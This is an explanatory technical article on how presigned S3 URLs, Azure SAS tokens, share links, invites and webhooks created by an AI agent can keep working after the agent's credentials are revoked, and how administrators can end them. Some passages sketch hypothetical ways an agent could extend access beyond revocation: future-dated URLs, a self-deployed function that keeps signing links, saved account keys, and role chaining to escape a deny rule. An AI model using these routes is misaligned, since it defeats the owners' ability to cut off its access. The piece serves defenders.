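# Links and secrets an AI agent leaves behind: presigned URLs, share links, invites and webhooks after its credentials are revoked

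## What a bearer capability is, and what can end it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling other software to read files, run code and send messages. It needs credentials to do this (a password, a key or a temporary token), and the people who run the agent can revoke them. But revoking the agent's credentials does not always end the access it has given to others through links.

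Suppose a company asks an agent to send a supplier a large set of drawings. The agent puts the drawings in cloud storage and creates a download URL. It also creates a share link for the covering document and an invite link to the company's chat workspace. Finally, it sets up a webhook, which automatically sends an HTTP message to the supplier's server whenever something changes. That afternoon someone notices odd behaviour and cuts the agent off. The download URL may stop working within the hour if the agent signed it with a temporary credential, or keep working for days if it used a permanent one. The share link and the invite probably still work, because on most services neither depends on the credential that created it. The webhook probably also keeps sending change notices to the supplier.

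### Signed links and recorded links

A bearer capability is a link or secret that grants access to anyone who presents it, without checking who they are. Download URLs, share links and invites are examples. A webhook is also one if its address is the secret, so that anyone who has the address can post messages to it. A webhook that sends data outward is strictly a subscription, but it can outlast the agent for the same reason a share link can.

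A signed link is a URL that specifies a file, the permitted operation and a time limit, and includes a cryptographic signature. The agent's software computes the signature from those details using a secret called the signing key. When someone uses the link, the service checks that the signature matches and that the link has not expired. The service doesn't need to keep a record of the link, and because the signing can happen entirely on the agent's machine, there may be no log of the link's creation either. AWS calls a signed link to one storage operation a presigned URL, and in *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* it describes these URLs as bearer tokens. Anyone who has one can use it repeatedly until it expires. If it was made for uploading, the holder can replace an existing file of the same name.

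A recorded link works because the service holds a database entry for it. The link contains little more than a long random string, which the service looks up to find the target and the terms of access. People with the right permissions can usually list these entries and delete one without affecting the others.

A signed link has no such entry, and Amazon's service has no control that revokes one presigned URL and leaves others from the same credential working. According to AWS, a presigned URL generally stops working when someone revokes, deletes or deactivates the credential behind it, whatever expiry the URL states. The lack of an entry explains why the security notes of *s3 mcp*, a package that lets agents create presigned URLs, warn that the URLs "cannot be revoked before expiration". The warning is correct about revoking a single URL on its own, but wrong as a general statement about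 Amazon's service.

### What "revoking the agent" can mean

The issuer is the identity under which the agent created a capability, and a single agent can act under several. The agent runs as a process on a machine and may use an employee's user account or a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. On Amazon's cloud, it may assume a role, which is a named set of permissions, and receive a role session, which provides temporary credentials with their own expiry. The storage or chat service can identify the requester only by the credential sent with the request. Slack, for example, describes its agent tools as creating channels "on behalf of the authenticated user", so the issuer is the employee, and disabling it would mean disabling the employee's account.

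The issuer can change within one task. AWS's *Understanding the MCP Server tools* lists an optional setting that routes an agent's individual requests, including those for presigned URLs, through different credential profiles. Two download links that an agent made a minute apart may therefore depend on different credentials.

"Revoking the agent" is loose talk for at least five acts, and they reach different links.

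| What the owner does | Signed links already issued | Recorded links already issued |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the process | No effect | No effect |
| Lets the agent's token expire | Ends links that this token signed | Usually no effect |
| Disables the account | Ends them if the service then refuses the account's keys | Depends on the service; the link often belongs to the file |
| Deletes the signing key | Ends every link signed with that key, including other programs' links | Usually no effect |
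| Removes the issuer's permissions | Ends them where the service checks permission at each use | Usually no effect |

Stopping the process is the most natural reaction but the least effective, because the links don't depend on the process once it has made them. Expiring tokens are also easy to overrate. Dropbox's setup guide for its agent server uses a short-lived access token, which the developer must replace when it expires. Expiry limits how long a stolen token is useful, but a shared link that the agent made with the token depends on Dropbox's record of the link, which remains after the token expires.

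### The general test

A signed link works at time *t* only if *t* comes before the link's own expiry and before the expiry of the credential that signed it, the service still accepts the signing key, and, where the service checks this, the issuer still has permission for the operation. Write *L* for the link's expiry, *C* for the credential's expiry, *K* for the moment the service stops accepting the key, and *P* for the moment the issuer loses the permission. Then the link ends at

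T(signed) = min(*L*, *C*, *K*, *P*).

Any term that does not apply counts as infinite. *C* is infinite for a permanent key, and *P* is infinite when the service never checks the issuer's current permissions.

A recorded link works while its record, its target and the governing policy all allow it. Let *R* be the moment the record expires or someone deletes it, *O* the moment the target goes, and *G* the moment an administrator's policy starts to forbid links of that kind. Then

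T(recorded) = min(*R*, *O*, *G*).

The second formula includes nothing about the agent. Some services tie a record to the account that made it, so removing the account sets *R*, but this has to be checked for each service.

Suppose an agent assumes an Amazon role at 09:00, with the default session of one hour, and at 09:20 signs a download link with a stated life of seven days. The company kills the process at 09:30. The link's stated expiry, *L*, is a week away, but the session credentials expire at 10:00, which is *C*. If nobody has changed the key or the permissions, the link works for another half hour. If the agent had signed with the permanent access key of a user account, *C* would not apply, and the link would work for the full week unless someone intervened. A share link created with no expiry has no end date until someone sets one.

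*K*, *P*, *R* and *G* count from when every server enforces the change, which can be later than when someone orders it; the gap is the propagation delay. Taking the minimum also assumes that nobody reverses a change. If a service checks the issuer's permission at each request and an administrator restores that permission before *L* and *C*, the link should start working again. The end time limits only when a request may start. AWS checks expiry when the request arrives, so a large download that begins just before the deadline runs to completion, though a client that loses its connection cannot resume. Services may add other limits. For example, the owner of an Amazon storage bucket can refuse any presigned request whose signature is more than ten minutes old.

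### Why such links exist, and how they leak

*Good Practices for Capability URLs*, a finding Tennison edited for the Technical Architecture Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, gives the fullest general guidance. It uses the term capability URL for an address that gives access to anyone who has it. Its examples include password resets, private calendar addresses and secret code snippets on GitHub.

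The main attraction of capability URLs is that people can delegate access without accounts. Someone arranging a meeting between organisations may not know who should attend from each. Instead of collecting every name first to set up accounts, the organiser can send a link to one representative per organisation, who passes it on. A client program can also log in once, receive a set of capability URLs and use them without authenticating each small request.

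File size is another reason to use links for storage. A presigned URL lets a file be transferred directly between the store and whoever needs it, and the recipient needs no Amazon credentials. Microsoft's *Work IQ SharePoint reference (preview)* describes a set of agent tools for its document service. Their file operations are limited to 5 MB, and they return binary files to the agent as encoded text. An agent moving several gigabytes of drawings therefore has good reason to ask for a link.

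These links can leak because most software does not treat a web address as a secret. People can read it off a screen during a presentation. Web servers record it in plain text in their logs, and browsers save it in their history. When a page opened through such a link loads an image from another site, the browser may send that site the full address in the Referer header. Third-party scripts on the page can read the address directly. Tennison also lists link shorteners, services that sync browsing history, unencrypted mail backups, and browsers that send visited addresses to a central server to check for phishing. A stray space can make a browser treat a pasted link as a search query. A crawler may pick up the link from any of these places and put the page into search results. Tennison was writing about browsers, but an agent's transcripts and tool logs also hold plain-text copies of the link.

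Leaks are a greater worry than guessing, which Tennison's recommended minimum of 120 bits of randomness makes infeasible. A leak is harder to detect because, as W3C noted in the first public draft of the guidance in February 2014, only clues such as an unfamiliar network address distinguish illegitimate access from legitimate access. If everyone received the same link, revoking it shuts out all of them. Tennison recommends issuing a separate link to each recipient so that the owner can revoke one without affecting the rest.

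### The dispute over secret URLs

People on the group's mailing list had disagreed for years about whether anyone should build on such links. Close's *Web-key*, a paper from Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory, had proposed an https address that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. Mendelsohn (2010), in *Web-keys*, objected that the web lacks the safeguards of a classic capability system. In such a system, the protected core of the operating system holds the tokens and controls every transfer, much as Unix manages a program's handles to open files. A URL is a string that browsers and mail programs may copy almost anywhere without breaking any standard, and the standard that defines URLs advises against putting passwords in them.

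Close's paper dealt with the known leaks one at a time. Mendelsohn replied that this works only when the cases are "known and bounded", and that browser makers are free to invent new ones. He cited a Google Docs link that Close had emailed to the list for its readers. A search engine had indexed the list's public archive, so anyone on the web could open the document.

Close (2010), in *Re: Web-keys*, denied that this was a failure. He had shared the document knowingly and kept edit permission for himself. He argued that no access-control mechanism between separate organisations can stop someone who is allowed to read something from passing it on, and that a system that appears to prevent this misleads its users. He added that Mendelsohn's argument would also count against passwords, since the standards do not forbid a browser from broadcasting every page it displays. He did not consider passwords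 and cookies a safe default either, because they let a hostile site trigger requests that the victim's browser sends with the victim's cookies.

The argument resumed when the 2014 draft appeared. Mendelsohn (2014), in *Comments on "Good Practices for Capability URLs" FPWD*, feared a slippery slope towards requiring browsers, proxies and logging software to keep URLs confidential. Meijer (2014) answered that designers could fix the leaks by placing the secret in the fragment, the part of an address after the "#", which browsers do not send to the server. He conceded that secret links are by nature significantly less secure than a true object-capability system, where a program can get access only through references that the system controls. The fragment is only a partial fix. In Close's design, a script on the page copies the key from the fragment into a second request, where a server can log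 it. Third-party scripts can also read fragments.Bearer secrets in signed storage links can't be protected this way, because the storage server has to receive the signature.

Close seems right about deliberate sharing and Mendelsohn about accidental copies, and accidental copies matter more after an agent has gone wrong. Neither man supposed that an issuer could know who holds a link. Anyone who wants to end a link has to do it at the service, because the copies can't be collected. Rees (2014) thought it was pointless to debate whether to use such links at all: "The ship has sailed." W3C's final guidance moved some way towards that view. In the draft, W3C called the risk of exposure "very high" and advised against capability URLs as the default choice. In the final version, it said the risk "can be quite high" without safeguards and dropped the advice about defaults.

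### How agents come to issue them

Many agents now reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets services offer tools for a model to call. Some of these tools create links. AWS (2026) announced in May 2026 that its MCP server was generally available. The server has a tool for presigned upload and download URLs, and a general tool that covers most of Amazon's more than 15,000 API operations. Dropbox, whose server was in open beta in March 2026, offers a tool that creates a shared link and can invite up to 25 viewers by email in the same call.

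Defaults vary widely between vendors. Box's *Available tools* lists the tools for single-use transfer URLs and for shared links open to anyone as off until an administrator turns them on. Elastic, a search-software company, sells a Dropbox connector whose links are open to team members by default, but can be set to "anyone with the link". The connector can also call any tool on Dropbox's server by name, so restricting the agent to the connector's named actions requires withholding that general call too. Merge gives agents a tool that opens a Google Drive file or folder to anyone with the link. Microsoft's SharePoint tools share a file only with recipients whose email addresses the agent supplies, and include no tool for anonymous links.

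Invites and webhooks are less prominent in these lists. Arcade's Slack connector for administrators lets an agent list workspace invitations and approve invitations to shared channels. None of the tools described here is specifically for creating webhooks, but an agent that can call a service's whole API, or run code against it, does not need a dedicated tool to create one.

The vendors' pages list what an agent can create, but they don't give the number of links that agents have left behind. They also document no case in which someone used such a link after the owner had revoked the agent's credentials.

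## Amazon S3 presigned URLs: the signing credential decides

Amazon's Simple Storage Service (S3) stores files, which it calls objects, in containers called buckets. An agent that can read an object can sign a URL that lets anyone with the URL download it. Sallai (2025), in *What is the ExpiredToken error with S3 signed URLs*, describes such a URL as a statement that "X is doing Y", where X is an identity and Y is an action. Whoever presents the URL uses X's permissions for that one action, so whether the URL keeps working depends on what happens to X.

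### The parts of the URL

AWS's *Authenticating Requests* has a worked example in which someone shares the file test.txt, from a bucket called examplebucket, for 24 hours from midnight on 24 May 2013. The address begins with the bucket's host name and the file's path. The rest consists of these parameters:

| Parameter | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| X-Amz-Algorithm | AWS4-HMAC-SHA256 | Version 4 of Amazon's signature scheme |
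| X-Amz-Credential | AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE/20130524/us-east-1/s3/aws4_request | The ID of the access key, then the date, region and service for which the signature is valid |
| X-Amz-Date | 20130524T000000Z | The start time, in UTC |
| X-Amz-Expires | 86400 | The URL's life in seconds, from 1 to 604,800 (seven days) |
| X-Amz-SignedHeaders | host | The request headers that the signature covers |
| X-Amz-Security-Token | (absent) | The session token, which appears only with temporary credentials |
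| X-Amz-Signature | 64 hexadecimal digits | The signature |

An Amazon access key has an ID, which the URL includes, and a secret, which it does not. The signing software puts the request into a standard form and hashes it, then combines the hash with the time, date, region and service to make a "string to sign". It also derives a key from the secret. Each step uses HMAC, a hash function that takes a key, so that only someone with the key can compute the result:

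derived key = HMAC(HMAC(HMAC(HMAC("AWS4" + secret, date), region), "s3"), "aws4_request")

signature = HMAC(derived key, string to sign)

The derived key is valid for up to seven days, which is why the URL's stated life can't be longer.

The signature covers the path and all the other parameters, so S3 rejects the URL if a recipient changes the expiry from 86400 to 604800 seconds or substitutes another file's name. The signature also covers the HTTP method, so nobody can upload with a download URL. It does not normally cover the content of an upload, because the signer doesn't know what the holder will send. The software signs the constant UNSIGNED-PAYLOAD instead of a hash of the content.

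The session token is the most informative part of a presigned URL found in an agent's transcript. If the URL has one, the agent signed with temporary credentials and the URL can't work for longer than they do; otherwise, the agent signed with a long-term key. The key ID usually shows this too, since Amazon's long-term key IDs begin with AKIA and its temporary ones with ASIA. No parameter shows when the session ends, so the stated expiry of a URL with a token is only an upper limit.

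Some presigned URLs use the older Version 2 signature scheme, which has three authentication parameters: AWSAccessKeyId, Expires and Signature. Expires is the time the URL expires, in seconds since the start of 1970. AWS's *Sharing objects with presigned URLs* still shows a Version 2 URL as the output of its Python example, with an Expires value that falls on 14 March 2025. Amazon is phasing out Version 2 but still supports it in some regions. The seven-day maximum comes from Version 4's derived key, and Amazon's reference for Version 2 gives no maximum. A search for leftover URLs should look for both forms.

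### What S3 checks when someone uses it

S3 takes the key ID from the request, looks up the matching secret, and recomputes the signature. According to AWS's Version 2 reference, if the result matches the signature in the URL, S3 treats the request as coming from the identity that owns the key. Deleting a key therefore disables its URLs, because S3 no longer has a usable secret to check them with.

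S3 accepts a request only if the signature matches, neither expiry time has passed, and the signer currently has permission. According to AWS's *Overview of presigned URLs*, the permission check covers policies (lists of rules that allow or deny actions) on the session, the user or role, and the bucket, as well as two kinds of policy that an organisation can apply across many accounts. A deny rule in any of these policies blocks the request.

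AWS's *Establishing guardrails and monitoring for presigned URLs* (2025) states explicitly that a presigned URL depends on the signer's permissions when it is used, not when it was signed. Removing a permission from the agent's role therefore disables URLs the role signed earlier that depend on it. Anyone with valid credentials can also sign a URL for any object, including one they cannot read. If an agent signs a URL for a file it cannot access and its role later gains access, the URL should start working.

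Presigned URLs are reusable, so an owner who wants single use has to build a separate mechanism. A download that starts before the URL expires can also continue long afterward. The S3 web console can share objects of up to 5 TB, which would take more than four and a half days to download at 100 megabits per second. AWS describes downloads continuing only in the case of expiry, but it also evaluates permissions for each request, so a new deny rule probably won't interrupt a running download either.

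### How long a seven-day URL lasts

Suppose an agent signs a URL at noon on a Monday and sets X-Amz-Expires to 604800. If nobody intervenes, the end depends on the credential:

| Credential that the agent signs with | Credential expires | URL stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term access key of a user | Never | Noon the following Monday |
| Role session with 20 minutes left | 12:20 | 12:20 the same day |
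| New role session of the default length | 13:00 | 13:00 the same day |
| New role credentials on a virtual machine | About 18:00 | About 18:00 the same day |

With 20 minutes left in the session, the URL works for about 0.2 per cent of its stated life.

The virtual machine in the last row runs on EC2, Amazon's service for renting machines. If the owner attaches a role to the machine, Amazon supplies it with temporary credentials, which last about six hours at most, and replaces them periodically. If the agent signs a URL with four-hour-old credentials, the URL has about two hours left. According to AWS, credentials in containers are usually replaced every one to six hours. An administrator can raise the limit on an ordinary role session from one hour to up to twelve, and other kinds of temporary credentials can last up to 36 hours.

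Presigned URLs generated in Lambda, Amazon's service for running code without managing a server, have a less predictable lifetime. Two developers who commented on AWS's *Why does the presigned URL for my Amazon S3 bucket expire* reported that URLs from their functions failed after about 12 hours, though one had set an expiry of a year. These are anecdotes, but AWS warns on the same page that services that assume a role don't always follow the role's session-duration setting, so that setting alone is poor evidence of when a URL from a Lambda function will stop working.

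The error message shows which limit a URL has reached. Sallai explains that S3 reports an expired signature when the URL itself has expired, and ExpiredToken when the credentials have expired.

A URL signed with a long-term key can work more than seven days after it was signed, because the seven-day limit runs from X-Amz-Date, which the signing software can set to a future date. S3 rejects the URL before that date but accepts it once the date arrives. AWS's *Additional guardrails* notes that temporary credentials limit this, since they must still be valid when someone uses the URL. A long-term key has no such limit, so an agent with one could sign a year's supply of URLs in an afternoon, each dated a week after the last. AWS calls future dating uncommon, but it means that waiting seven days after an agent's last action doesn't guarantee that its URLs have stopped working. If the agent had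 a user key, someone has to deactivate the key or deny its permissions.

Developers often treat early expiry as a fault, and their fixes can make URLs harder to shut off. AWS's advice on ExpiredToken errors includes using longer-lived credentials "where appropriate". A URL signed with a user's permanent key can last the full seven days, but it no longer expires with a session. Another developer in the comments wanted to avoid creating a permanent key and built a Lambda function with its own web address. The address contains a signed expiry date, and when someone opens it, the function signs a new S3 URL and redirects the visitor to it. Each S3 URL is short-lived, but the address can keep supplying new ones until its own expiry date. An agent that can deploy code could build the same thing. Revoking the agent's session would not stop the function, because it signs with its own role. The owner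 would have to remove the function or that role's permissions.

### The WithSecure tests

In *Pre-signed at your Service*, de Jager (2023) of the security company WithSecure tested whether a presigned URL still works after the machine or user that created it is removed. He first gave an EC2 machine read access to a bucket through a role and signed a URL on the machine. He then terminated the machine, as an administrator might after noticing an intruder. The URL kept working from outside for 6 to 6.5 hours.

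He also signed two URLs as a user. For the first, a policy on the user account gave the user access to S3, and the URL stopped working when he deleted the user. For the second, the user assumed a role and signed with the role session, and the URL kept working for an hour after he deleted the user.

De Jager doesn't give the number of runs, or the age of the machine's credentials when he signed. His results match the credential lifetimes that Amazon documents, apart from the extra half hour on the machine. Anyone waiting for such a URL to expire should allow for that half hour.

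AWS says a presigned URL generally stops working when its credential is revoked, deleted or deactivated. The test with the machine is consistent with this, because terminating a machine does none of these things to its credentials. Amazon had issued them for a fixed period, and they remained valid after the machine was gone. Deleting the user who had assumed a role removed the user's own key, but the URL didn't depend on that key because the role session had signed it. The deletion removed the credential that the URL depended on only when the user had signed the URL directly.

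AWS also uses the word "revoke" loosely. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can revoke such credentials before they expire, while *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* states that "you can revoke these credentials". Both refer to the same procedure. AWS can't recall temporary credentials, but it evaluates their permissions at every request, so an administrator can make them useless with a rule that denies everything. In the notation of the previous section, deleting a user's key sets *K*, while "revoking" a role session sets *P* and leaves *C* unchanged.

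The same gap appears when a company disables an account in its own login system. AWS's security blog gives the example of an employee who assumes a role at 8 a.m. for a 12-hour session. An administrator disables the employee's login at 9 a.m., but the session continues until 8 p.m. If an agent had been working under that login, URLs it signed with the session could also work for another 11 hours.

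### Ending a URL early

If an agent signed with a user's long-term key, deactivating the key disables every URL signed with it, including any with a future date. The URL contains the key's ID, so the administrator can tell which key to deactivate. Any other program that uses the key also loses access. Deactivation does not end role sessions that the agent started with the key, for the same reason that de Jager's role-session URL kept working after the user was deleted. If an agent had both a key and a role, the administrator has to deal with both.

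Changing permissions works for both users and roles, and an administrator can limit the change to one operation on one file. A rule that denies the agent's role permission to read drawings.zip disables every download URL the role signed for that file, while its URLs for other files continue to work. This is the closest S3 comes to cancelling a single URL, but if the role signed separate URLs for two recipients to download the same file, the rule disables both.

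Adding a deny rule is safer than removing the rule that allowed access, because the bucket may have its own policy that gives the agent's role access, and AWS warns that this access remains unless someone explicitly denies it. Administrators can't edit roles that come from IAM Identity Center, Amazon's central sign-in service, though, and have to revoke the sessions in Identity Center. They also can't change the permissions of an account's root user, or of certain temporary credentials that the root user creates.

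Moving the file is another way to stop downloads, because the URL contains the file's exact path. However, anyone with an upload URL can still create a new file at the old path.

#### Revoking every session of a role

For a role, the S3 owner can use the "Revoke active sessions" button in Amazon's console. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the console then attaches a policy called AWSRevokeOlderSessions to the role. The policy denies all actions on all resources to sessions whose credentials were issued before a cut-off, which the console sets about 30 seconds in the future to allow for propagation delay. It checks aws:TokenIssueTime, the time at which Amazon issued the credentials. Requests that use a user's long-term key have no such value, so the policy doesn't affect them.

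However, every program with a current session of that role loses access at once. Each must get new credentials before it can continue, and users of Amazon's command-line tool may have to clear the old ones from its cache. De Jager thought this disruption might stop an administrator from acting quickly when other workloads shared the role. He also found no easy way to list the active sessions and choose which to end.

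An administrator can end fewer of the other sessions by setting an earlier cut-off. Suppose an agent's only session began at 09:00, and other programs hold sessions of the same role that began at 08:40, 09:10 and 09:50. Using the button at 10:00 would end all four. A cut-off of 09:01 ends only the agent's session and the one from 08:40. The administrator needs the agent's start time from CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in an account. If the agent renewed its credentials at 09:30, the cut-off has to be later than that, which ends more of the other sessions.

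The policy also doesn't block sessions started after the cut-off, so an agent that can still assume the role can start a new session and sign more URLs. The administrator therefore has to remove the agent's ability to assume the role as well.

#### Denying one session

A rule can instead name the session to block, using either of two identifiers. This works even when a stranger presents the URL, because Amazon checks the properties of the session that signed it.

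The value aws:userid combines the role's unique ID with a session name chosen by whoever assumed the role. A rule that matches it blocks the agent's session without affecting the role's other sessions, as long as their names differ. De Jager didn't test this, but it would suit his case of several workloads that share a role. However, the agent can use its first role to assume a second one, which Amazon calls role chaining, and choose a different session name. A rule that matches only the first session does not block URLs from the second.

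The value aws:SourceIdentity avoids this problem. The program or login system that starts a session can set it to a name for the original user or an agent. It stays fixed during the session and carries over when the session assumes another role, so one rule can block everything the agent signed through a chain of roles. But this only works if someone set the value when the first session began, because it can't be added later.

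AWS shows how to put both tests in a service control policy, which applies across an organisation's accounts. The policy has no effect in the management account, so the administrator needs a separate policy on the roles there. If the agent used role chaining and no source identity exists, AWS recommends revoking all current sessions of the second role, which again disrupts other workloads using that role.

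#### Denying access at the bucket

The bucket's owner can put the deny rule in the bucket's policy, which also covers signers from other companies' accounts. The rule can name a user or role, or match a source identity. The example in AWS's guide to disabling credentials needs a correction to work against download URLs, because its rule applies to the bucket itself, while reading a file is an action on an object inside the bucket. To cover the objects, the rule needs "/*" after the bucket's name, as in AWS's other examples.

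If nobody knows which credential signed a URL, the bucket owner can block all presigned URLs. AWS's *Amazon S3 Signature Version 4 Authentication Specific Policy Keys* gives a bucket policy that denies any request with its authentication in the URL, regardless of who signed it or when. This is the broadest option for a single bucket. AWS warns that it also stops people from uploading and downloading through the S3 console, which uses presigned URLs.

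A rule that blocks presigned URLs doesn't block presigned POSTs, which are web form uploads that carry the signature in the request body instead of the URL. The owner can block both by allowing only requests that carry their authentication in a header. In a bucket policy, this stricter rule also breaks direct copying between Amazon's regions unless the owner exempts requests that Amazon's services make on a user's behalf.

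### URLs that the agent obtained but did not sign

All these methods depend on knowing who signed the URL, and it isn't always the agent. AWS's *Appendix A*, in its guide to presigned URLs, lists Amazon services that create them:

| Service | Who signs | Default life |
|---|---|---|
| S3 console, download button | The logged-in user, with temporary credentials | 5 minutes |
| S3 Object Lambda, which changes files as users fetch them | The user or role that requested the file | 61 seconds |
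| Lambda, when someone requests a function's code | Amazon | 10 minutes |
| Elastic Container Registry, for one layer of a packaged program | Amazon | 1 hour |
| Redshift Spectrum, which queries files in S3 | The role that the customer assigned to it | 1 hour |

The agent's owner can't control the two URLs that Amazon signs. When an agent calls Lambda's GetFunction operation, the response includes a URL for downloading the function's code. Lambda signs this URL itself, and the code is in the Lambda team's bucket. Conditions on the agent's session, such as a restriction to the company's network, don't apply to the URL. Revoking the session shouldn't affect it either, and the owner can't add a deny rule to Amazon's bucket. The owner can only wait for the URL to expire, which currently takes ten minutes, though AWS doesn't commit to that figure. The URL for a container registry layer lasts an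 hour. AWS notes that users don't generally call the operation that returns it themselves, though an agent with the necessary permission could.

Object Lambda, by contrast, gives the customer's function a URL that carries the permissions of whoever requested the file, not those of the function's own role. If the function leaks the URL, removing the function's permissions doesn't disable the URL, but it lasts only 61 seconds and will probably expire before anyone can react. Redshift Spectrum doesn't expose its URLs, so an agent can't pass them on.

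Some operations in SageMaker AI Studio, Amazon's environment for machine-learning work, have "presigned" in their names but use a different mechanism. Their URLs contain a token that expires after five minutes instead of the signature parameters described above. S3's rules about presigned requests don't apply to them.

A company's own software can create the same problem with longer-lived URLs. Suppose an agent asks an internal document service for a download link, and the service signs an S3 URL with its own role or key. Disabling the agent's account stops it from asking for more links, but doesn't affect the ones it already has. If the service uses a permanent key, those links can last for up to seven days from their start date. To end them early, the administrator has to act on the service's credential or on the bucket, which may interrupt the service's other users. The key ID in X-Amz-Credential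 shows which credential to investigate.

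## Azure shared access signatures: three kinds, three ways to end them

Azure, Microsoft's cloud, stores files as "blobs" in containers, and each container belongs to a storage account. A storage account can also hold tables, message queues and file shares. An agent can share any of these with a signed link, made by adding a string of parameters called a shared access signature (SAS) to the resource's address.

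An agent signs an account SAS or a service SAS with the account key, a secret that belongs to the storage account and gives full access to it. An account SAS can cover several storage services, while a service SAS covers one. The agent signs a user delegation SAS with a temporary key that Azure issues to the agent's identity in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Azure can therefore trace a user delegation SAS to the agent, but it can't trace the other two kinds to anyone.

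| Event | Account SAS | Service SAS | User delegation SAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's sign-in token expires | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| An administrator removes the agent's roles | No effect | No effect | Ends it, perhaps after a delay |
| An administrator disables or deletes the agent's Entra account | No effect | No effect | Unclear |
| An administrator replaces the account key | Ends it | Ends it | No effect |
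| An administrator turns off shared-key access | Blocks it | Blocks it | No effect |
| An administrator deletes a stored access policy | No effect | Ends it if it refers to that policy | No effect |
| An administrator revokes the delegation keys | No effect | No effect | Ends it, perhaps after a delay |

### Links signed with the account key

According to Microsoft's *Create a service SAS for a blob with .NET*, an agent can sign with the account key if it has the key or if its identity has permission to list the storage account's keys. Once the link is signed, Azure checks only the signature and the link's terms, not the agent's identity. In the formula for signed links, *C* and *P* are therefore infinite, and the link lasts until its stated expiry, *L*, or until Azure stops accepting the key, *K*. Azure sets no upper limit on *L*.

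The report *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, from the cloud-security company Wiz, explains that when someone creates an account SAS in Azure's web portal, the browser downloads the account key and computes the signature itself. Azure doesn't log this and, as with presigned URLs, an administrator can't list the links or revoke just one.

Removing the agent's permission to list keys stops it from fetching the key again, but if it saved a copy, it can still sign new links. So can anyone who finds the key in the agent's transcript. Wiz cites a Microsoft report that attackers already issue powerful SAS tokens as a back door into storage accounts they have compromised.

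Replacing the account key invalidates every link signed with it and cuts off every program that uses it until someone supplies the new one. A storage account has two keys, and a SAS doesn't show which one signed it, so an administrator who doesn't know which key the agent used has to replace both. They should first remove the agent's permission to list keys, because otherwise the agent can fetch the new ones.

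An administrator can also turn off shared-key access, Azure's term for authorizing requests with the account key. Azure then refuses account and service SAS links but still accepts user delegation links. In *use user delegation key to get blobs*, a proposed change to a Microsoft project on GitHub, a developer reports that a program could not fetch backup files when shared-key access was off, and fixes it by using a user delegation key. Turning off shared-key access doesn't change the account keys, so if someone turns it back on to repair another program, old links that haven't expired should work again. Replacing the keys avoids that risk.

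### Stored access policies

A service SAS is easier to end if its creator tied it to a stored access policy, a named record in Azure that sets the start time, expiry and permissions for links to a container, queue, table or file share. *Manage access with stored access policies*, part of a Microsoft training course, gives the example of vendor-read-policy, which allows reading and listing from 1 April to 1 May 2026. The SAS contains the policy's name instead of those terms, and Azure looks them up each time someone uses the link. The link combines the two types described earlier, because it needs both a valid signature and a record held by the service.

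Deleting the policy ends every SAS that refers to it, and Microsoft says this happens immediately. Setting the policy's expiry to a past date or removing its permissions has the same effect. The account key doesn't change, so other programs that rely on it keep working.

Each container can have only five policies, which makes it harder to follow Tennison's advice to give each recipient a separate link that the owner can revoke. An agent that shares files with 12 suppliers would need three containers to give each supplier its own policy. Otherwise, some suppliers would share a policy and lose access together.

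Policies also work only for service SAS links, and nobody can add one to an existing link. An agent with the account key can sign a service link on its own terms, without a policy, so deleting all of a container's policies may leave some of its service links working.

Sivakumaran (2023), in the WithSecure report *Delete and ReSAStore*, warns that links disabled by deleting their policy work again if someone creates a policy with the same name and suitable terms. Restoring a policy's permissions or extending its expiry can also revive links. Sivakumaran recommends never reusing a policy name. WithSecure also published de Jager's Amazon tests.

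### Microsoft's own leak

An account SAS can go unnoticed long after it is published. Microsoft's AI researchers shared open-source code and image-recognition models through a public GitHub repository called robust-models-transfer, which included an Azure link for downloading the models. The SAS in that link covered the whole storage account. According to Wiz, whose researchers found it in June 2023, it also exposed 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' workstations. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees.

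The SAS allowed full control, so anyone with the link could also have deleted or overwritten files. The models were in a format based on Python's pickle, which can run code when a program loads a file. An attacker could have added malicious code to the models and waited for other researchers to download them.

According to Wiz's timeline, the link first appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. On 6 October 2021, someone changed the expiry date to 6 October 2051. They must have signed a new SAS to do this, because the signature covers the expiry date. Like the Amazon developers who wanted longer-lived URLs, they apparently saw the expiry as a fault to fix. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft invalidated it two days later. By then the storage account had been open to the public for almost three years, and the SAS had more than 28 years left.

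Microsoft (2023) said the two workstations had belonged to former employees and that the leak exposed no customer data. Neither company reports that anyone other than Wiz used the link to reach the private files. Microsoft's scanner had detected the link in the repository, but Microsoft wrongly marked the finding as a false positive.

Wiz blamed the exposure on sharing data through account SAS tokens and advised against using them with outsiders. Microsoft said that Azure had no vulnerability and that an owner can revoke a SAS at any time by replacing its parent key. Microsoft revoked the token within two days of learning about the link, which supports its point about revocation. But the link had been public for almost three years by then, which supports Wiz's complaint that administrators cannot list these tokens. Microsoft's post recommends an expiry of one hour or less for every SAS.

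### How an agent creates a user delegation SAS

Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS*, the technical reference for these links, describes the process. Once an administrator has given the agent's identity a suitable role, the agent takes three steps:

1. It signs in to Entra ID and receives an access token.
2. It sends the token to Azure Storage and requests a user delegation key, which can be valid for up to seven days.
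3. It writes the link's terms in a fixed order to make a string to sign, then computes the signature from that string and the key.

The computation uses the same keyed hash function as Amazon's:

signature = Base64(HMAC-SHA256(delegation key, string to sign))

Base64 turns the result into text. The agent can do the third step on its own machine and repeat it for any number of links while the key is valid.

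Microsoft's example gives access to a file called blob1.txt for eight hours on 24 May 2023. Its main parameters are:

| Parameter | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sp | rw | The holder may read and write |
| st, se | 01:13:55 and 09:13:55 UTC | Start and expiry of the SAS |
| skoid | An ID | The identity that requested the delegation key |
| sktid | An ID | The organisation's Entra directory, called a tenant |
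| skt, ske | 01:13:55 and 09:13:55 UTC | Start and expiry of the delegation key |
| sip | 168.1.5.60-168.1.5.70 | The network addresses that may use the link |
| sr | b | The link covers one blob |
| sig | A string of text | The signature |

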